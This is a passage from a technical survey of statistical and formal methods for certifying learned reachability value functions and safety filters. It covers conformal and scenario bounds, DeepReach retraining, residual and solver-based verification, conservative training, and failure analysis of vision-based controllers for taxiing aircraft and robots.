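Because δ is a maximum, one badly misjudged state can determine it. A larger batch finds rarer failures, so more simulation shrinks the certified set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead choose a candidate safe set, simulate N random states from it and count the failures k. The guarantee then holds for any ε that satisfies

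Σ_{i=0}^{k} (N choose i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β.

The left side is a binomial tail, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if a fraction ε of the set fails. When this probability is at most β, a failure rate above ε is implausible. With k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For 10,000 rollouts and β = 10⁻³, the bound is about 0.07% with no failures and about 0.24% with ten failures, which is an observed rate of 0.1%.

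For the three cars, the 2022 method certified 0.56 of the state space at a safety level of 99.999%. Lowering the level to 99.974% raised this fraction to 0.81. In another calculation for the same cars, 731 of 3,684,118 rollouts (0.0198%) failed. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula bounds the true failure rate at about 0.0265%, so very high confidence adds only about a third to the observed rate.

The permitted unsafe fraction rises from 0.001% to 0.026% of the whole certified set, but the failures could all lie in the added region near the edge of the set. In that case, up to about 0.08% of the added region could be unsafe.

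### Conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* puts error margins on the output of any model. It scores calibration examples held out from training, with higher scores for worse results. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

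Suppose an engineer draws 99 random states from a candidate safe set and scores each by −J(x), so a failed rollout has a score of zero or more. If there are no ties, the score of a hundredth random state is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score. If four of the 99 rollouts failed, the 95th smallest score belongs to a successful rollout, so the new state is safe with probability at least 95%. For N states and k failures, the same reasoning gives a probability of at least (N − k)/(N + 1).

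This probability is an average over both the calibration set and the new state, so the safe fraction for any one calibration set may be lower. Across calibration sets, the fraction of states below a threshold set at a fixed rank follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. The β-quantile of this distribution is a lower limit on the safe fraction, and the binomial formula above gives the same limit.

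Lin and Bansal show why the two methods agree. After discarding the k worst scores, the scenario method finds the smallest number that is at least as high as every remaining score. This is the largest remaining score, which conformal prediction also uses as its threshold. They conclude that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem in general, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proved such a strong relationship before.

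Their conformal proof has a weak step, because it sets the error rate to (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting the failures k. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) explain in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that a conformal error rate must be fixed before the failures are counted. They repair such arguments by dividing β by N + 1, which covers every possible count at once. For the 731 failures, this raises the bound from about 0.0265% to 0.028%.

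The original bound can also be validly derived without conformal prediction. Dietrich and colleagues describe the *holdout method*, which tests a fixed set on fresh samples and inverts the binomial tail for the number of failures observed. This method gives the same formula, with no penalty, when the candidate safe set is chosen before the rollouts.

### Retraining on the rollouts

If many rollouts fail, no level of the learned value function gives a large safe set. The function may rank states badly even though the policy works well from many of them. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the value network on rollouts of the original policy to predict J(x). They leave the policy unchanged and use the retrained network only to choose which states to certify.

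The retraining loss gives an error a weight of 1 if the prediction is too optimistic and 0.001 if it is too cautious. Lin and Bansal then find the highest value that each version of the network predicts for a failing state in a separate validation set, and keep the version for which this value is lowest. The value estimates the level they would need for the correction. The table shows the certified volume at a safety level of 99.99% and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

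| Problem | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the plain rocket problem, much of the recovered volume lies in the lower left of the state space. The learned values there were inaccurate because trajectories from those states leave the region on which the network was trained, but the policy still landed the rocket. A grid solution over a bounded region has the same difficulty because it has no information from beyond the edge.

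The third problem becomes a reach-avoid problem by adding a forbidden zone 100 metres high beside the landing area and forbidding altitudes below that area. DeepReach's original values yielded no safe set at the required level. The result of 0.19 therefore comes from a policy that was useful in states that its own value function did not mark as safe.

### Choosing a set after seeing the results

A guarantee for a fixed set can fail if the engineer uses the same rollouts to choose the set. With β = 0.05, each of twenty candidate levels may have a 5% chance of passing wrongly, so an engineer who tests all twenty and keeps the largest one that passes has no useful guarantee. The engineer can fix this by dividing β by the number of candidates or by testing the chosen set on a new batch of rollouts.

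The 2022 algorithm draws a new batch in each round, and the last batch tests a level that earlier batches determined. But an unsafe set could pass by chance in any round, so the risk grows with the number of rounds. The risk is negligible here because a set that is more than 0.1% unsafe passes a round of 75,683 rollouts with a probability of about 10⁻³³. Even over a hundred rounds, these probabilities add up to far less than 10⁻¹⁶. The 2023 results also use β = 10⁻¹⁶, which is small enough that the total probability of error stays low even when many levels are compared. The risk is greater when engineers use the same formulas with β = 0.05 and a few hundred simulations.

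### Small volumes and large errors

The guarantee limits the fraction of the certified volume that is unsafe, but not how unsafe those states are or how far they extend. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes this point about conformal guarantees for reachable sets in general. A set can contain nearly all the probability and still be far from the true set in *Hausdorff distance*, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Bounding that distance requires further conditions on the geometry, the dynamics and the density of the samples.

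The difference grows with dimension. If the certified set is a cube with sides of length 1, an unsafe cube that occupies 0.1% of its volume has sides of length 0.1 in three dimensions. In nine dimensions the sides have length 0.46, almost half the range of every variable.

The guarantee also depends on how the engineer draws the states. Lin and Bansal draw them uniformly, but a system in use does not visit states uniformly. A safety filter makes this mismatch worse because it intervenes only at the boundary of the certified set, so the nominal controller can bring the system close to it. Learned values there are just above the threshold and are the most likely to have the wrong sign.

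The braking car shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the algorithm stops at the level 3.9, where only 0.0015% of the certified states are unsafe. A driver approaches the obstacle at a steady 20 m/s, and the filter brakes when the learned value r − v²/25 falls to 3.9. The car is then 19.9 metres from the obstacle but needs 20 metres to stop, so it crashes every time. The certificate is still correct, because it covers random starting states from which the safe policy acts immediately.

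### Certifying the system in use

One answer is to sample whole trajectories of the filtered system. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use conformal prediction twice. They first measure how much the learned value overestimates the result of following the safe policy, and subtract a high quantile of this error from the learned value before deciding whether to switch to that policy. They then draw new starting states from the distribution expected in use, run the system with its nominal controller and filter, and apply the binomial bound to the number of failed trajectories.

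The second step is necessary because the first changes the states the system visits. The first step's calibration data come from a filter that switches at zero, but the final filter switches earlier. In a simulated ten-variable overtaking task, switching earlier did not steadily reduce violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the safe policy then had to act in states unlike those in its training data, and that 50 trials may have been too few to show the trend.

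The ensemble filter combines five value functions trained from different random initial weights. It lets the nominal controller act if at least one corrected value is positive, and otherwise follows the policy with the highest corrected value. The nominal controller alone violated the constraints in 46% of the 50 trials. Filters using a single value function did so in 2% to 22%, and the ensemble in 4%. The ensemble protected against a poor value function without requiring anyone to identify it, but it did not beat the best one. Its two violations in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence.

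A filter can instead adjust while the system runs. Successive states on a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each state helps determine the next, so ordinary conformal prediction does not apply. Huriot and colleagues use *adaptive conformal inference*, which updates an effective error rate after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ·(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and err_t is 1 if the latest prediction overestimated safety by more than its margin and 0 otherwise. An error lowers α_{t+1}, which widens the next margin and makes the filter more cautious. Over T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ). With α₁ = α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this bound is 0.017 after 1,000 steps.

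The bound needs no assumption about the distribution of states, but it permits errors in about 20% of the steps, and these can cluster just before a crash. The errors also concern the learned value, and the same network produces both the prediction and the correction, so a filter can meet its target while the network is wrong about real danger. In the Safety Gymnasium driving task, the fixed threshold led to an average of 140 unsafe steps per 1,000, while the adaptive filter led to between 20 and 54. A step counted as unsafe when the learned value was too low, so these figures do not directly measure collisions.

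In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) concentrate the samples near the system's current position. They first certify a cautious region for the whole task. When the system is outside that region, they place a ball around the nearest point on its boundary, simulate random starts in the ball, and shrink the ball until a fresh batch of simulations has no failures. If the current state is inside the ball, the learned policy stays in control. Otherwise, a planner tries to steer the system back to a certified region.

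In 500 simulated starts of a twelve-variable drone race, this combination reached the gate safely ahead of the opponent more often than the learned policy or the planner alone. The certificates were weak because Smith and colleagues used 158 samples with ε = 0.1 to keep the batches small enough to run during flight, so up to 10% of a certified ball may fail. The calculation still took 126 milliseconds per step on average, but the controller had to act every 100 milliseconds. They also state that their bounds hold for the sampling distributions and not for the states the drones visit.

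### Disturbances

Both papers by Lin and Bansal assume no disturbances and name worst-case disturbances as future work. Their proof relies on J(x) ≤ V(x), which can fail when a rollout does not include the worst disturbance. A successful rollout then does not prove that the state is safe.

Simulating against a learned adversary bounds the failure rate only against that adversary. If the adversary is too weak, like the earlier one that reduced the car's braking by only half as much as the road could, rollouts from some unsafe gaps succeed no matter how many the engineer runs. The confidence 1 − β does not account for a stronger adversary, so the simulations do not restore the proof of safety.

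If the disturbance is random and its distribution is known, an engineer can sample it along with the starting state, as in Dietrich and colleagues' setting. The binomial bound then applies to failures under that distribution. This may be enough for ordinary gusts of wind, but it gives up the guarantee against every permitted disturbance, which was the reason for posing the problem as a game. Bounds on the residual avoid this difficulty because the Hamiltonian already accounts for the worst disturbance, so there is no need to search for it with rollouts.

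## What a small residual proves

DeepReach's training makes the residual small on average over random samples, but a function with a small average residual can still be far from the true value function.

The two-peak zigzag described earlier is a false solution of |φ'| = 1 between −1 and 1, where the viscosity solution is 1 − |x|. Rounding off each of its three kinks over a width of 0.002 makes it smooth. The residual is then zero outside these three stretches and at most 1 in size inside them, so its average size is at most 0.003. Yet at x = 0 the function is about 0 instead of 1. If each stretch is only a millionth wide, a batch of 65,000 random samples will usually miss all three.

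The largest residual reveals the problem, because it stays at 1 however narrow the rounding is.

### The convergence theorem for DeepReach

Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proves that DeepReach converges if training drives the largest error to zero. The loss in the theorem is

max_x |V_θ(x, T) − l(x)| + λ·max_{x,t} |min{ ∂V_θ/∂t + H, l − V_θ }|.

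Mathematicians call this kind of maximum the supremum norm. If the loss goes to zero over a sequence of networks, so does the largest difference between V_θ and V over any closed, bounded region. The theorem holds for any training algorithm. It gives no convergence rate, so an engineer can't use it to bound the error in the value from a particular loss.

The theorem assumes bounded inputs and speeds, and a bounded region that trajectories do not leave under optimal play. It also assumes a classical solution, meaning that V has a continuous gradient everywhere. Under these assumptions, Hofgard also shows that networks with arbitrarily small loss exist.

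Actual training does not meet these conditions. DeepReach minimizes an average rather than the maximum, and Hofgard notes research on related equations suggesting that such losses may not lead to the true solution. A program that used the maximum could compute it only over sampled states, and training stops before the loss reaches zero.

The smoothness assumption also excludes many reachability problems. The value function of the two-aircraft game has a kink where the evader can turn left or right with equal success, although Hofgard does not consider the assumption a concern for that game. When the value function has kinks, it may be impossible to bring the largest residual close to zero. For example, with the equation |φ'| = 1, even a rounded version of the correct solution has slope 0 at its peak, so its residual there has size 1.

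Changing the loss still helped in practice. Hofgard started with a network for the two-aircraft game that had been trained on the average loss for 100,000 epochs, or about 16 hours. Training it for another 1,000 epochs on the largest sampled error took about five minutes and noticeably reduced the maximum error in V. The tube improved for head-on encounters, where the original network had been least accurate.

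### From the residual to a sound tube

For a failure target, the residual is dangerous only when ∂V_θ/∂t + H is negative. V_θ then falls along the trajectory even under the best control, so the learned value was too high. The *shortfall* is the amount by which ∂V_θ/∂t + H lies below zero.

Suppose the shortfall is at most ρ at every state and time, V_θ equals l at the final time, and V_θ is never above l. Now lower V_θ by ρ for each second left:

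W(x, t) = V_θ(x, t) − ρ·(T − t).

Subtracting this term leaves the spatial gradient and therefore H unchanged, but it raises the time derivative by ρ. So ∂W/∂t + H is never negative, and W is a subsolution. The comparison principle puts W at or below V, which means that

V_θ(x, t) ≤ V(x, t) + ρ·(T − t).

If the horizon starts at time 0, every state in the true tube has V ≤ 0 and therefore V_θ ≤ ρT. Raising the threshold from 0 to ρT gives a set that contains the whole tube. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for differentiable functions.

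For the braking car, the analyst who assumed 11 m/s² instead of 10 used the function r − v²/22. Its shortfall is v/11, which is at most 1.82 for speeds up to 20 m/s. With a horizon of 2 seconds, the new threshold is 2 × 1.82 = 3.64. At 20 m/s, the corrected rule requires a gap of more than 21.8 metres, although any gap over 20 metres is enough.

The function was 1.82 metres too high at that speed. The bound is twice that because it applies the worst shortfall to both seconds, although the shortfall shrinks as the car slows.

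The bound on the shortfall has to hold at every state the trajectories can pass through. If an engineer checks it only inside a box, the result applies only to initial states from which the system can't leave the box within the time horizon.

Kinks can make the bound useless even when the learned values are accurate. In the earlier example of a point that moves right at speed 1 and steers up or down around an obstacle, V = (1 − x₁ + |x₂|)/√2 near the centre line. A smooth network has to round off the valley at x₂ = 0, and at the bottom its slope in x₂ is zero. Steering can't raise the value there, so H is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The shortfall is about 0.71 however narrow the rounding is, so a 3-second horizon would need a threshold of 2.1. A smooth function can avoid the shortfall by being less accurate. For example, (1 − x₁ + x₂)/√2 has none, but it certifies only states from which the point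 can pass above the obstacle.

### Proving the bound with a solver

Checking samples can't prove that a bound holds everywhere. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of formulas. They write the network, its derivatives and the Hamiltonian as formulas, and the solver searches for a state and time at which the error exceeds a chosen bound. If none exists, the bound holds throughout the region. If the solver finds a counterexample, they retrain the network with 10% of the samples near that counterexample and run the solver again.

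If the error at the final time is at most ε₁ and the size of the residual is at most ε₂, then the learned value function V_θ differs from the true value function V by at most ε₁ + ε₂·(T − t). Raising the threshold on V_θ by this amount gives a set that contains the tube, and lowering it by the same amount gives a set inside the tube.

No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind exactly, so the solver, dReal, allows a small numerical tolerance. It may report a counterexample that isn't real, but if it finds none, this proves that none exists.

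In the published example, Solanki and colleagues computed a forward reachable set over one second for a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity in which the control sets the acceleration. They used a network with one hidden layer of 16 sine units.

| Bound on the error in V | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23 minutes | Proved |
| 0.27 | 22 seconds | Counterexample |
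| 0.27, after 3 minutes of retraining | 46 minutes | Proved |
| 0.243 | 92 minutes | Proved |
| 0.2187 | 4 minutes | Counterexample |

Further training could not reach the last bound. Proofs take longer than counterexamples because the solver has to rule out a counterexample in every part of the region. The best result is also fairly loose. The initial set is the disc where x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 ≤ 0, and raising that threshold to 0.243 would enlarge the disc's radius from 0.71 to 0.86.

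*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki et al.) adapts the approach to value functions that add up a discounted running cost. Adding a constant ε to such a function changes the residual of its equation by exactly λε, where λ is the discount rate. A residual of at most λε therefore limits the error to ε, however long the horizon is. But discounting makes the values small. In the earlier example with a discount rate of 1 per second, the value at −3 was about −0.008, so an error bound of 0.01 couldn't confirm that this state is unsafe. The paper's certified example is again a double integrator.

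### Infinite horizons and relative bounds

Without discounting, the bound ρT becomes infinite on an infinite horizon. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, shows that this is not just a loose estimate, using the system x' = −x with a residual that can be kept below any chosen positive level but fades so slowly along each trajectory that its integral over time is infinite.

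Liu studies problems in which a controller steers a system to the origin and accumulates a running cost, part of which, Q(x), depends on the state. If the residual is at most ε·Q(x), it must shrink as the system approaches the origin, and the learned value is within a fraction ε of the true optimal cost. The total cost under the controller derived from this value is then at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε) above the optimum, or about 2% for ε = 0.01.

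Liu tested this on a pendulum with two state variables, verifying the bound with α,β-CROWN, a neural network verification tool, on an H100 GPU. Verifying a network with one hidden layer of 100 units took 27 seconds and gave ε = 0.0013. With 800 units, verification took 654 seconds and ε fell to 0.00014. The residual and Q(x) both approach zero near the origin, which makes the bound hard to verify there, so Liu bounds the residual's second derivatives in that region.

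These networks are much larger than the one in CARe, but the problem is easier because its value function is smooth near the origin. The relative bound doesn't apply directly to tubes, which have no running cost to compare the residual with.

### Verifying safety without accuracy

A safety filter can work without the true value function. It only needs a set that is viable and lies outside the failure set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify exactly these two properties for systems that move in discrete steps. With positive values for safe states, the conditions are

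- every state with V_θ > 0 has l > 0,
- from every state with V_θ > 0, some input leads to a next state with V_θ > 0.

A function that is far too low can still pass, in which case it certifies only a small part of the viability kernel.

The networks use ReLU units, which are either off and output 0, or on and output their input. A *mixed-integer linear program* represents whether each unit is on with a variable that is 0 or 1, and everything else in the network is linear. With 64 units there are up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns. The solver can rule out many of them at once, but the remaining search may still be long.

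Yang and colleagues identify three obstacles to handling larger problems. First, counterexamples become extremely sparse in high dimensions, yet a single one invalidates the certificate, so they search for many at once along the boundary of the safe set before using the slower solver. Second, retraining on counterexamples shrinks the safe set, sometimes to nothing, so they add a loss that brings back acceptable states from which the system can enter the set in one step. Third, verification time typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and even a relatively small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours. To reduce this time, they train the network to have fewer linear pieces.

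The method produced verified value functions for all nine benchmark tasks. Most earlier methods had worked only on systems with fewer than four state variables or a special structure. Two had reached six variables, but training took hours and the certified regions were small.

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the two conditions to the function Q(x, u) from reinforcement learning. Training uses the discounted safety backup, which can label states safe even when failure from them is unavoidable. Verification catches these errors because it checks the conditions directly, regardless of how Q was trained.

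Over a short step, the control's effect on the value is roughly the control input times a quantity that depends on the state. An ordinary network represents such products poorly, so Li and colleagues use two branches, one for the state and one for the state and control together, and multiply their outputs. On four tasks, the verified safe set was 67% to 90% of its size before the final verification stage. With an ordinary network, the verified set was empty on all four.

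Neither method includes a disturbance, so neither certifies a game.

| Work | Inputs to the network | Network | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues | 2 state variables and time | 1 hidden layer of 16 units | 92 minutes |
| Liu | 2 state variables | 1 hidden layer of 800 units | 11 minutes |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 state variables | "relatively small" | over 2 hours |
| Li and colleagues | 3 to 6 state and control variables | 2 branches, each with 2 hidden layers of 32 units | not given |

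The solvers proved different properties, so the times are not a direct comparison. All four networks are also much smaller than DeepReach's.

A *Lipschitz bound* can also give a proof. If the residual changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state and time lies within h of a point on a test grid, then the residual's largest value anywhere is at most its largest value on the grid plus L·h. Suppose each variable ranges from −1 to 1, L is 10 and L·h must be no more than 0.01. If distance means the largest difference in any variable, the grid needs 1,000 points per axis. With time as one of the axes, that is a billion points for two state variables and 10²¹ for six. For large networks, the computable bounds on L are often far above the true value, so the grid has to be even finer.

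*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for a value function designed to be Lipschitz. Givens and colleagues object that both this approach and Lin and Bansal's sampling correction enlarge the unsafe set by the size of the worst violation without changing the training objective that caused the violation.

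### Training for a subsolution

Givens and colleagues change the training itself. Their method, Conservative DeepReach (ConDR), trains the network to lie below the true value function, so that its errors make safe states look unsafe and not the reverse. It represents the value function as

V_θ(x, t) = l(x) − (T − t)·softplus(O_θ(x, t)),

where O_θ is the network's output and softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is always positive. As in the construction of Singh and colleagues, V_θ always equals l at the final time, and the softplus also keeps it below l at every earlier time. The only remaining condition for a subsolution is that q = ∂V_θ/∂t + H must not be negative, and training has to achieve this.

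The main term of the loss is max{0, m − q}, where m > 0 is a safety margin that allows for error. With m = 0.02, a state with q = 0.01 satisfies the condition for a subsolution but still adds 0.01 to the loss.

On its own, this term allows a function that labels every state unsafe, because a value that drops steeply as the remaining time grows has a large q. A second term, min{|q − m|, l − V_θ}, prevents this by pushing either q towards m or V_θ towards l. A third term, max{0, q − m}, has a small weight and helps the optimization.

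Givens and colleagues tested the main term alone on Air3D. The network labelled every state unsafe, so the filter was always in control, presumably with a gradient that gave no useful direction. In simulation, 35% of runs ended in a collision, about twice as many as with no filter.

The guarantee concerns the exact solution V_m of the equation with the margin:

min{ ∂V_m/∂t + H − m, l − V_m } = 0, with V_m(x, T) = l(x).

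V_m is a subsolution of the original equation, so it is never above V. In turn, V − m·(T − t) is a subsolution of the equation with the margin, so it is never above V_m. For a horizon of length T, this gives

{V ≤ 0} ⊆ {V_m ≤ 0} ⊆ {V ≤ mT}.

For the point that moves right at a speed between 1 and 2 and must avoid [0, 1], take m = 0.02 and a horizon of 3 seconds. The true tube is [−3, 1], the tube of V_m is [−3.06, 1], and the outer set is [−3.06, 1.06].

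The margin m also allows for errors in the model. If q is at least m everywhere under the modelled dynamics, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most m, then V_θ is still a subsolution for the real system. To test this, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed. Collision rates stayed steady until the relative change in speed reached about m, then rose. Larger margins made the tube less accurate.

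### How conservative training performed

The comparison below includes MADR, which adds adversarial simulations to DeepReach's training. Air6D is the two-aircraft game in joint coordinates, and its true tube is known from the three-variable game.

| Measure | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D: unsafe states labelled safe | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% |
| Air6D: unsafe states labelled safe | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
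| Air6D: safe states labelled unsafe | 0.32% | 0.40% | 0.65% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables: collisions | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables: collisions | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

On Air6D, ConDR reduced the share of false safe states by a factor of about 20 and roughly doubled the share of safe states it rejected. On Air3D, four of the five trained networks had no false safe states, so the average share of false safe states comes entirely from the fifth.

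The collision rates come from simulations that used each learned function as a least-restrictive filter. Without a filter, 15.5% of the three-vehicle runs and 8.5% of the quadrotor runs ended in a collision. DeepReach's filter prevented almost none of the quadrotor collisions, while ConDR's prevented about four in ten. Givens and colleagues had not verified that the starting states were safe, so some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable.

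That explanation doesn't apply to the Air6D runs that began from verified safe states. Against a learned adversary, 7.8% of these runs ended in a collision with ConDR, compared with 9.8% with DeepReach. A network that mislabels only 0.06% of unsafe states can still make a poor filter, because the filter depends on the values and gradient near the boundary.

An engineer could also make DeepReach more cautious by raising its threshold. Givens and colleagues compared the sizes of the unsafe sets after adjusting each method's threshold to reach the same rate of false safe states. With at most 1% false safe states, ConDR's set was about 2% smaller than DeepReach's on Air3D, but the two were nearly equal on Air6D. The stronger evidence for ConDR comes from the filters on Air3D, where the other methods needed a higher threshold to avoid all collisions and intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

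ConDR's guarantee applies to the exact solution V_m, not to the trained network, which only approximates it. Givens and colleagues estimated the remaining violations from 200,000 random states and times. ConDR violated the subsolution conditions at 1% to 3% of these points, and DeepReach at 25% to 52%. They also used a conformal bound to find, with 99.9% confidence, a level that the violation stays below on 99% of the sampled distribution. On the quadrotor, this level was 0.158 for ConDR and 0.231 for DeepReach.

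The comparison principle requires a limit that holds everywhere, and the other 1% may contain much larger violations, for instance along kinks. Givens and colleagues therefore don't claim a formal certificate for the shifted tube. Proving one for the quadrotor would require checking a network with 14 inputs and 512 units per layer, but the SMT solver in CARe took 92 minutes to check one with three inputs and 16 units.

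## Closed loops with a fixed neural controller

The optimal value function shows whether any controller could keep a state safe. Checking whether a particular trained neural network keeps it safe takes one substitution in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

### Substituting the policy

Write π(x) for the network's output at state x. Putting π(x) in place of u removes the maximum over the control, so the Hamiltonian becomes

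H(x, ∇V) = min_d ∇V·f(x, π(x), d).

For example, suppose a network always brakes the car at 5 m/s², half of what the brakes allow, and the road can reduce this by up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car slows at 3 m/s². If the car has enough time to stop, the value function is r − v²/6, so the car needs almost 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

Only the disturbance still has a choice, so the union of the exact-time sets now equals the tube.

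Without a disturbance, the minimum disappears too. Wherever V is below l, the equation becomes

∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, π(x)) = 0.

This is a linear transport equation, so the value stays constant along each trajectory. A single rollout therefore gives the value at its starting state, in any number of dimensions and without a grid. Solving the equation is worth the extra computation mainly when there is a disturbance, because simulating would require guessing the worst one, or when the engineer wants a map of all the failing states.

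### Reading the two tubes together

The policy's tube is more informative next to the optimal one. The table compares them for the half-strength network without a disturbance.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Can any control avoid the crash? | Does this network avoid it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 metres | No | No | A lower speed or earlier detection |
| Between 20 and 40 metres | Yes | No | A better network or a safety filter |
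| Over 40 metres | Yes | Yes | Nothing needed |

Gaps between 20 and 40 metres lie in the network's tube but outside the optimal tube. A crash from one of these gaps is a controller failure because it was physically avoidable, and a filter based on the optimal value function could prevent it.

Comparing the tubes can also reveal numerical errors. The optimal tube lies inside the policy's tube, so if a state appears only in the optimal one, at least one of the calculations is wrong.

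### Controllers that steer by camera

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) analyzes controllers that use camera images by treating the image as a function of the vehicle's state. In a fixed environment, each state produces one image, which the controller turns into a control input. The camera and controller together therefore form a policy π(x) that depends only on the vehicle's state, and the hundreds of thousands of pixel values don't have to be added as state variables. There is no formula for the camera, but a grid solver needs π only at the grid points, so a photorealistic simulator can render an image for each.

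The first test is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. Its state is its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. A network estimates the distance and heading from a 360 × 200 colour image taken from the right wing, and a simple control law steers the aircraft back towards the centreline. The system fails if the aircraft is at least 10 metres from the centreline. With 101 grid points per axis, the method needs about a million images.

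Chakraborty and Bansal computed one tube for the network and another for the same control law with perfect estimates. The difference between them shows the effect of perception errors. That difference doesn't separate the controller's failures from unavoidable ones, because the control law isn't optimal even with perfect estimates. The tube for perfect estimates lay inside the network's tube, but this isn't guaranteed, since a wrong estimate can happen to produce a better turn.

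Many of the additional failures occurred near the edges of the runway, where an aircraft pointing away from the centre has little of the runway in view. The tube was larger to the right of the centreline because the camera on the right wing has a poorer view from that side. It was also unusually large at 110 metres along the runway. In a simulation from there, the aircraft steered towards a marking at the side of the runway instead of the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. The same starting position was safe at night, when the marking was too dark to affect the network's steering. At another position, darkness hid the centreline and made the tube larger.

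The second test is a wheeled robot with five state variables, which are its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. A network takes a 224 × 224 colour image, the robot's speed and turn rate, and a goal position, and outputs a waypoint. A planner then steers the robot towards the waypoint. The researchers computed a reach-avoid tube on about 24 million grid points, and the states outside it are the failures. When the robot started close to furniture, it clipped table corners and chair legs. In other failures, it drove at gaps that were too narrow for it, or into a glass door or one particular wall. Changing that wall's colour in the image moved the waypoint back to the open floor.

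Chakraborty and Bansal didn't compute an optimal tube for the robot. They argue that the robot is fully controllable, so a perfect controller would succeed from every state outside the obstacles. This can't be exactly right if the robot's acceleration is limited. At 0.3 m/s, with braking limited to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 9 centimetres to stop, so if it starts 5 centimetres from a wall, heading straight towards it, no controller can prevent the collision. Some of the failures near furniture may therefore be unavoidable.

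| Test | Time for the grid method | Estimated time to simulate from every grid point |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 3 variables | 6.5 hours | 67.5 days |
| Robot, 5 variables | 6.5 days | about 11,000 days |

The grid method spends most of its time rendering images and querying the network, once per grid point. Ordinary simulation repeats this work at every step of every run. But an engineer could store the controller's outputs at the grid points and use that table to simulate a million runs without rendering more images. Neither test has a disturbance, so those runs would give the same map, apart from numerical error. Most of the saving therefore comes from storing the outputs rather than from solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

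Chakraborty and Bansal also argue that the tube exposes failures that are hard to find by simulation, but random simulation found the runway-marking failure after an average of 145 runs, which take less than 15 minutes at about six seconds each. The stronger argument for the tube is that it shows how far each failure region extends and can reveal failures that the engineer didn't know to look for.

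### From a map to an alarm

A camera-based controller doesn't have the true state during operation, so it can't look that state up in the map. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) therefore labels an image as a failure if the state and conditions that produced it lie in the network's tube. A classifier trained on these labels can raise an alarm from the image alone.

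One version of the analysis uses DeepReach instead of a grid and adds time of day and cloud cover, for five variables besides time. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 on a grid. However, time of day has only three possible values and cloud cover only two, and neither changes during a run. The problem is therefore six separate three-variable problems, and the result gives little evidence of how the method would perform on a system with five changing state variables.

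The classifier was tested on five runways in evening light, which was absent from its training data. On average, it flagged 99.2% of the failure images and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. At San Francisco, one of two runways also absent from the training data, it flagged nearly every failure image, but its overall accuracy was only about 71%, mostly because of false alarms.

Chakraborty and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose an alarm threshold that should flag at least 99.5% of failure images. They note that this guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which isn't the case for a new runway. The guarantee also depends on the learned tube. If DeepReach misses a failing state, the classifier learns to treat the image from that state as safe. Calibration can't reveal the mistake because it uses only images labeled as failures.

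An alternative method, labeling images by the error in the network's estimate, often gave the wrong label because the aircraft recovered from some large errors, while some small ones led it off the runway. Disagreement among five separately trained networks was also unreliable, because they sometimes agreed on a wrong estimate.

In one version of the system, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image, which reduces the network's failure tube from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%. The system processes 25 images per second, so stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and about 50 metres. An aircraft near the edge can leave the runway before it stops. Some of the remaining failures may therefore result from slow braking rather than missed alarms.

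### When the controller uses an estimate with memory

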